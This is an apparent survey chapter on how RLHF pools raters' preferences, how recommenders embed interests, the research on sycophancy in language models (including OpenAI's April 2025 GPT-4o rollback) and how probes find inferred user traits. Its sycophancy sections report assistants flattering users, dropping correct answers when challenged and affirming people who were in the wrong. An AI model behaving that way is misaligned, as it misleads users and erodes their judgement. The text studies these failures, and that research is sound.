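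Pooling can lose information even when raters have the same tastes, because they may be applying different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. They tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The pooled model could not represent that some raters would have firmly rejected the answers that others found useful.

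### How a third answer changes the winner

Borda count also makes the result depend on which answers the raters saw. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers x, y, z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. If the dataset contains only x and y, x wins by 60 to 40. Adding z and sampling all pairs equally often gives these results:

| Answer | Share preferring it to x | Share preferring it to y | Share preferring it to z | Borda count |
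|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

Now y wins, although nobody's preference between x and y has changed. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares puts y ahead of x by about 0.31. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model gives y about 95% of the time. If the data had included only x and y, it would have given x 98% of the time.

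Whether this is a fault depends on how much people value each answer. In this example, y is nobody's last choice, and many people would call it the fairer result. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, including a third answer makes the result worse. Answer a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair, yet b gets the highest Borda count because 90% of people prefer it to c, while only 60% prefer a to c.

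Raters could exploit this. In the example with x, y and z, the 60% who prefer x could pretend to like z better than y. The Borda count of y would drop to 0.43 and x would win again.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later results that limit how far the Borda result applies. If only one person labels each pair, as in many datasets, RLHF follows pairwise majorities and picks the answer that beats all the others head to head, if there is one. However, a single label can't show that people are divided. Reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also make RLHF follow pairwise majorities, but this would not help the low-income students, who lost to a majority.

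### How far the outcome can fall short

These examples show that pooling can produce a poor result but not how poor it can get. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a minimum loss for each group of users. They divide the population into groups and compare the model trained on pooled ratings with one trained for a single group u. The shortfall, measured by that group's own reward function and including the RLHF penalty, is at least

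constant × ε × (1 − η(u)) / β²

Here η(u) is the group's share of the ratings, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The result assumes that ε is positive and that rewards are linear functions of a fixed, bounded set of features. With two groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, the factor 1 − η(u) is 0.91 for the minority and 0.09 for the majority, so the minimum loss is ten times larger for the minority. A smaller β raises the minimum loss for both groups.

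Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. Part of it is unsurprising, since no single answer can be best for two groups that want different ones. The result does not apply if the prompt reveals the user's group.

They tested the effect with a model of seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. They then measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

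| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time the minority is outnumbered 2 to 1, as expected if training works like a vote. At 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss, so maximizing its score would tend to produce answers that these users like less. The effect could be weaker with real raters, who are probably less consistent than GPT-4 following an assigned preference.

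In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on the pooled ratings wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained the model to raise the reward of whichever group was worse off, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

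*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the average loss to users. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. With a distortion of 2, users could get half the average value that was possible. In the paper's model, values range from 0 to 1, and each rater follows the Boltzmann rule, with a constant κ for how reliably they choose the answer they value more.

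Raters who choose in this way reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because they make more mistakes when they care less. In the example with values of 1 and 10, if κ is 1, the 60% who slightly prefer x vote for it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always vote for y, so x gets 44% of the votes and y wins. As κ grows, the mistakes disappear, and the votes no longer reveal how strong the preferences are.

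Even with unlimited votes, some loss is unavoidable. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

on some populations with many possible answers. Gölz and colleagues suggest a κ of about 4.6, which means that a rater chooses the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The minimum is then 2.34. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. That method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it never fits a reward model. RLHF always does worse than the minimum in the worst case, but without a penalty for leaving the starting model its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 5.5.

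With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. The following numbers, for a κ of 4.6, adapt the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this:

| Answer | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average value | Votes won against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose raters have almost always compared a and b with c, and hardly ever with each other. Because b does slightly better against c, it gets a higher reward than a. This wouldn't matter if c were easy to reach, but if the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty keeps training from moving far towards it, which leaves a and b as the real options. The model learns to write b, and users get about a fifth of the value that a would have given them.

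This can happen when the answers that people compared come from a different source than the model being trained. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the source is the same. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the sampling of pairs is correlated, so that some answers appear together unusually often. They note that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from very different users, so the top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that serves people best on average.

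Worst cases are a poor guide to typical ones, and the one measurement based on real ratings found distortion far below the theoretical limit. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) turned people's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison per person, then checked the result against ratings they had kept back. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everyone and 1.08 when the choice could depend on a person's groups, so treating everyone alike did cause some loss. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than open-ended conversation.

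### Who the raters are and how much they disagree

The harm from pooling depends on how much people disagree. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues found earlier that pooled RLHF differs from averaging the raters' individual choice probabilities by a variance term that depends on how widely their preferences are spread.

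*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and filled in a survey about themselves. In about two-thirds of the conversations, the researchers asked them to discuss their values or something controversial, so the data contain more disagreement than everyday use would. Even this sample was not representative of the world, because all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

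Respondents largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied widely. A single reward may therefore lose little when it covers factual accuracy, but could lose a lot when it covers how to discuss abortion.

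The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this was probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still chose a different model in most of those comparisons. We can't tell from a single choice whether someone has a lasting preference or just liked one answer that day.

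Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 raters choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the American sample as a whole appeared to do better than when the raters were representative, but non-white participants did worse.

Disagreement can also disappear before anyone votes if the candidate answers are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between an answer from Llama 3.3 and three prepared answers, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People within each country varied a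 great deal, although most were near the middle.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as a developer might before asking for ratings, about 85% of the sets contained no traditional answer and about 70% contained no security-minded one. Raters who would have preferred a missing kind of answer could not express that preference, and no later voting rule could recover it. When the researchers instead asked the models for four answers with diverse values, traditional answers appeared in 60% of the sets and security-minded ones in 53%.

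Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The 41% figure is less certain than the failure of the candidate sets. The main analysis left out all cases where a participant chose Llama's answer, so it may exaggerate the difference between people and models. An automated judge also classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80–91% of the prepared ones.

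*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that trained reward models differ in how closely they match people's opinions overall, but that they consistently match the same demographic groups better than others. Replacing one reward model with another may therefore improve the average match without changing which groups are served worst.

### What fits into a short vector

A recommender gives every user a separate vector but has to combine all of that person's interests in it. Suppose that the first entry stands for cookery and the second for cycling. Recipes have the vector (1, 0), cycling videos have (0, 1), and a user who likes both equally has (0.7, 0.7). With only two dimensions, gardening has to go somewhere in the same plane, and training happens to put it at (0.7, 0.7):

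| Item | Item vector | Score for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Cycling video | (0, 1) | 0.7 |
| Gardening video | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 |

The system recommends gardening, though the user has never shown any interest in it. Adding a third dimension would fix this particular mistake, because gardening could have its own axis, on which the user would score 0.

Adding dimensions would not help someone whose interests are unequal. A user with the vector (0.8, 0.2) gives every recipe a score of 0.8 and every cycling video 0.2. If the system retrieves the hundred highest-scoring items and has at least a hundred recipes, it retrieves no cycling videos. This resembles the Pinterest case that Fan and colleagues described. A more sophisticated model may then rank the retrieved items, but it cannot promote anything that was not retrieved.

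The number of dimensions also limits which rankings are possible. With one dimension, there are only two, an order and its reverse. With two dimensions, each pair of items changes places twice as the user's vector turns through a full circle, so n items can appear in at most n(n − 1) orders. For ten items, that is 90 of the more than 3.6 million orders a person might have in mind. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that, in general, the number of possible rankings has an upper bound that grows exponentially with the dimension. A short vector therefore rules out most rankings of a large catalogue, however much data the system has about the user.

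Ohsaka and Togashi connect this limit to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. In their experiments, low dimensionality widened the gap in rank between popular and obscure items, and they also gave a theoretical explanation. A possible geometric reason is that an item with a long vector scores well with many users at once, which suits popular items. Suppose a little-known blog about cycling to restaurants has the vector (0.4, 0.4). For any user whose two entries are positive, either the recipe or the cycling video will score higher, because the larger of two positive numbers is always more than 0.4 times their sum. The blog will therefore never rank first, even for its ideal reader. With more dimensions, an obscure item is more likely to have a direction in which no popular item outscores it.

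Another solution is to give each user several vectors and score an item by whichever fits it best:

score = the largest of u₁ · v, u₂ · v, …, uₖ · v

If two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), represent the user who likes cookery and cycling equally, recipes and cycling videos each score 1, and gardening scores only 0.7. Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) built a system of this kind, called PinnerSage, for Pinterest. It groups a user's recent actions into clusters and represents each cluster by one of the posts in it rather than by an average. The number of clusters can vary by user. To illustrate the danger of averages, the researchers described a user interested in painting, shoes and science fiction, whose averaged vector landed near posts about energy-boosting breakfasts.

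Such a system still has to divide the feed among a person's interests. PinnerSage gave more weight to clusters with frequent and recent actions. Someone who looks at shoes every day and plans to take up painting again in the spring will see mostly shoes, even though the system has stored both interests correctly.

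## How training on approval produces agreement

Pooling raters hides their differences but preserves any weakness they share. Researchers have long suspected that raters share a weakness for being agreed with, and that RLHF turns it into sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when correction or qualification is needed.

An assistant should agree with a user who says that the Seine runs through Paris, so agreement alone is not sycophancy. A reply can also be sycophantic while contradicting what the user said. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

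Under the proposed mechanism, raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong, so a reward fitted to their choices is higher for agreement, and training makes agreement more common. The choices don't show whether a rater picked an answer because it was good or because it was pleasant.

### Early evidence about raters

The best-known evidence for this mechanism comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

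They then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ got a value of +1, 0 or −1 for each pair, and a regression estimated its weight α:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

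This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, and no feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. The matching feature treated true and false beliefs the same, so the regression can't show that raters rewarded agreement with false ones.

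Another experiment tested this with 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

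Optimizing for the reward had mixed results. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization. As n rose to 32, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It was still more sycophantic than when the researchers gave the same reward model a conversation that opened with a request for truthful answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor feedback to what users said they liked, but it was already sycophantic when that training began.

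### When optimization increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that can explain such mixed results. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let W₁ be the average over the endorsing answers of exp(r/β), the factor by which RLHF with penalty constant β favours an answer with reward r, and let W₀ be the average over the rest. Then

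change in the share of endorsing answers = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / (pW₁ + (1 − p)W₀)

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when W₁ is greater than W₀. Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, endorsing answers all score 0.2 higher than corrections, and β is 0.1. Training then raises the share of endorsing answers to 76%. If the starting model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the share would have risen to 7%, so a model that rarely makes a mistake before training has some protection.

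When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition is approximately that endorsing answers have the higher average reward. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, 95% of endorsing answers score 0, and the most charming 5% score 2. If the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time, training with β at 1 lowers that to 17%. Training with β at 0.1 raises it to over 99%, and nearly all of those endorsements are the charming answers.

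For each pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer, the log-odds that a rater chooses the endorsing answer are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who choose it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds across pairs equals the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, the average log-odds must exceed a margin that depends on the error to guarantee that endorsing answers have the higher average reward.

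A majority of votes for agreement is therefore not enough for optimization to increase sycophancy. Suppose 60% of raters choose the endorsing answer in each of nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth, where the correction is excellent. Endorsing answers win 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds of choosing them are about −0.1, so weak optimization would reduce sycophancy.

Raters may favour answers that endorse a false belief because agreement feels supportive or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

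They also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β × ln(W₁/W₀))

In the example with a constant gap of 0.2, λ is 0.2. The penalty brings sycophancy back to the starting model's level, not to zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that don't exceed that level, the corrected one is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They did not train a model with the correction. In practice, it would need a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward, but it is unclear whether the minimal penalty would preserve more of RLHF's benefits.

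Shapira and colleagues tested the condition. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

### Whether raters prefer agreement where it is wrong

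A grader can separate sycophancy from warranted agreement only if it assesses whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built such a grader at Meta. A language model labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader records inappropriate agreement only when a reply fails to challenge a claim that should be challenged. It matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and the agreed labels of five experts on 93% of another 99.

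Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets of human preferences. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns give the gap for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
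|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That conclusion is fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but in Chatbot Arena the gap is larger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so this result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, although the datasets also differ in many other ways.

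RLHF could also amplify these small gaps, as it does other narrow majorities. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons where the two answers differed in agreeableness. If a Bradley–Terry reward depended only on agreeableness, RLHF with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35 for HH-RLHF and about 2.7 for Community Alignment. Real rewards depend on many other qualities, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the votes, so the actual effect is unknown.

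### When an automated judge rewards deference

Developers who use language models as judges have to tell them what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether telling a judge to reward a good quality could lead it to reward sycophancy. From 3,602 values in a catalogue based on real conversations, they selected 20 that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

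Several of the rubrics equated the value they were scoring with deference. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asked for a supportive assistant could end up optimizing for deference without noticing.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing the value and the other emphasizing its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasize the opposites. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so emphasizing a value added only about two percentage points. Supportiveness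 had the largest difference between its two rubrics, at 6 points.

All 20 values showed a difference in the same direction, and the average difference grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end. This is good evidence that training can amplify a bias in a rubric. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the values to produce it and used only one 3-billion-parameter model. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences went the other way.

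### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, which fits a third study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on stored profiles.

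Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial may have missed the problem partly because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If such clicks favour flattery, a model rewarded for them becomes more flattering, and the change looks like an improvement in any trial that counts them.

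The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

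This is the clearest real case of approval training going wrong, but it relies on OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### What flattering answers do to users

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer soon after reading it. Cheng and colleagues compared such judgements with the answers' effects. They first found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human respondents did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of cases where users of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

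Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic group rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than the other group. In the imagined disputes, these differences were 43–62% and 21–28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, they apologized or admitted fault in 75% of cases after a critical reply, but in only 50% after an affirming one.

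Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions. A thumbs-up after such a chat would record that the user liked it, but not that they had become less willing to apologize. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their rating of it but did not reduce its influence on them. A warmer or more machine-like tone did not change that influence.

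The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. They also measured people's intentions after one exchange, not their later behavior. They still support the main assumption behind the claim that training on approval produces agreement, which is that people rate answers higher when those answers leave them with a more flattering view of their own conduct.

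### Which stage of training is to blame

Approval can't explain sycophancy that appears before preference training, which usually follows pretraining on ordinary text and fine-tuning on example answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on instructions alone made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's opinion, by 26% for the smallest model. The fine-tuned models also tended to agree with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when a user endorsed them, although most of the models rejected them otherwise.

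*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small families of open models through every stage of training. Three tests measured giving in to rebuttals, echoing opinions and flattering users who asked for personal advice. In all nine combinations of family and test, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score before the preference stage began. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came after that stage, when OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, although this stage did not use human approval as its reward.

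Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model they tested already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The other is abandoning an answer when the user objects. When asked only "Are you sure?", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while fine-tuned models abandoned many correct ones. In the Tülu 3 family, this behaviour peaked after fine-tuning, and the preference stage then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage.

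Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim overcomes that answer's initial lead over the alternatives. Later training usually increased this lead, so a model could change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

The preference stage can still have a large effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before that stage and 32% afterwards. The stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In about half the pairs, the answer labeled better came from a large model and the other from a small model of the same family, with no rater choosing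 between them. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The preference pairs contained no obvious examples of sycophancy, so filtering out flattering answers would not have removed the cause. A human taste for flattery doesn't directly explain this increase either, because the training picked up a difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points when they tested the same stage of OLMo 3. Their rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations. The model already gave in to about 60% of them before the preference stage, which may have left less room for an increase.

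On this evidence, human approval is one cause of sycophancy but probably not its main origin in the open models researchers have traced. Deference to a user's claim begins in pretraining, giving in to objections begins at fine-tuning, and preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy. The GPT-4o episode suggests that changing the reward can still make a widely used assistant much more sycophantic in a single update.

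Even the fine-tuning results don't fully rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for these open models came from larger commercial models that had already been trained on human preferences. An open model could therefore learn sycophancy from the answers of a model that had learned it from human raters, and a study that starts with the open model's own training can't detect this.

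## Finding the user's inferred traits inside a language model

Sycophancy is usually a response to something the user said, such as a guess or an objection. A language model can also respond to traits the user never mentioned. If it recommends a cheap airline, it may have inferred that the user is poor, or it may recommend that airline to everyone. The reply doesn't show which, so researchers look for the inference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

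### How probes and steering work

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers and forms a vector h. A linear probe for a trait, such as being over 64, computes

P(trait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

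The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from conversations whose users have known traits, while the language model stays the same. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain enough information to predict the trait.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used the probes in a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Labelled conversations with real people were scarce, so the researchers had language models play users with particular traits.

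The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a reading probe, they added the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations from the point where the model would complete it. For a control probe, they took the activations from the end of the user's message, just before the reply. The added sentence prompts the model to guess, so a reading probe may detect an inference that the model would not otherwise have made. Control probes avoid this problem, and the researchers used them for steering.

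Steering changes the activations while the model writes, by adding a multiple of the probe's weights:

h′ = h + N × w

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (0.5, 0.4), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The probe then gives the trait a probability of 65%. Steering with N = 0.5 changes the activations to (1.5, −0.1) and raises the probability to 96%. Adding w always raises the probe's estimate, even if the model doesn't use that direction, so steering is evidence that the model uses it only if the reply also changes.

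In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, a lecture on this work, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described a user in Boston asking a chatbot how to get to Hawaii. When the user's inferred socioeconomic status was "middle", the chatbot said that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. After the researchers steered the inferred status to "low", the chatbot said there were no direct flights. The two answers can't both be right, so steering changed the information the user received as well as the style.

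### What the wording gives away

The probes were very accurate, but the role-played users may have made the task easy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training simple classifiers on the same conversations. The classifiers counted words, pairs of words and short runs of characters, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Most common category |
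|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

Every reading probe was within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scored below it. The classifier did about as well, at 91–98%, when given only the user's side of the conversation. A probe could therefore reach its published accuracy by detecting words like "retirement", even if the model had inferred nothing about the person who wrote them.

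Some of these cues may also reflect the writing style of the language models that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. But for gender, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 77%, so weaker cues in those conversations probably explain much of that drop, rather than a difference in style.

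The re-analysis doesn't show that the model lacks a user model. The conversations were written to reveal the traits, which left almost no room for a probe to do better than the wording. Garg measures what a probe adds as

share of the available room = (probe accuracy − wording accuracy) / (1 − wording accuracy)

The wording classifier's 98% accuracy leaves only two percentage points for a probe to gain. A one-point difference therefore changes the probe's share of the possible improvement by half, so the measure is of little use here. It is more informative for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Earlier researchers had trained such probes on statements comparing numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The probes reached 97%, which is 94% of the possible improvement over the classifier. A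 similar test for user traits would train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another that shares none of the same words.

### Evidence that word counts cannot explain

Viégas and Wattenberg described a test that keeps the car brand the same but changes who owns the car. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison for brands from Kia upwards. If the user's inferred status rises much more with the price of the user's own car than with the price of the friend's, word counts can't explain it, because a classifier that adds up points for words gives "Rolls-Royce" the same number of points in both sentences. They present the results as evidence that the activations represent the user and not just the words.

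Steering can test whether such a representation affects the reply. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop poster at the machine learning conference ICML, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined probes and steering in a causal mediation analysis. This method tests whether a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step, here a "User Model" inside the language model. They first used probes to measure how a user's traits changed the activations, then edited the activations and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. Editing the activations had the same effect as stating the trait in the prompt. As they gradually raised the user's inferred socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. They report consistent results across several open models.

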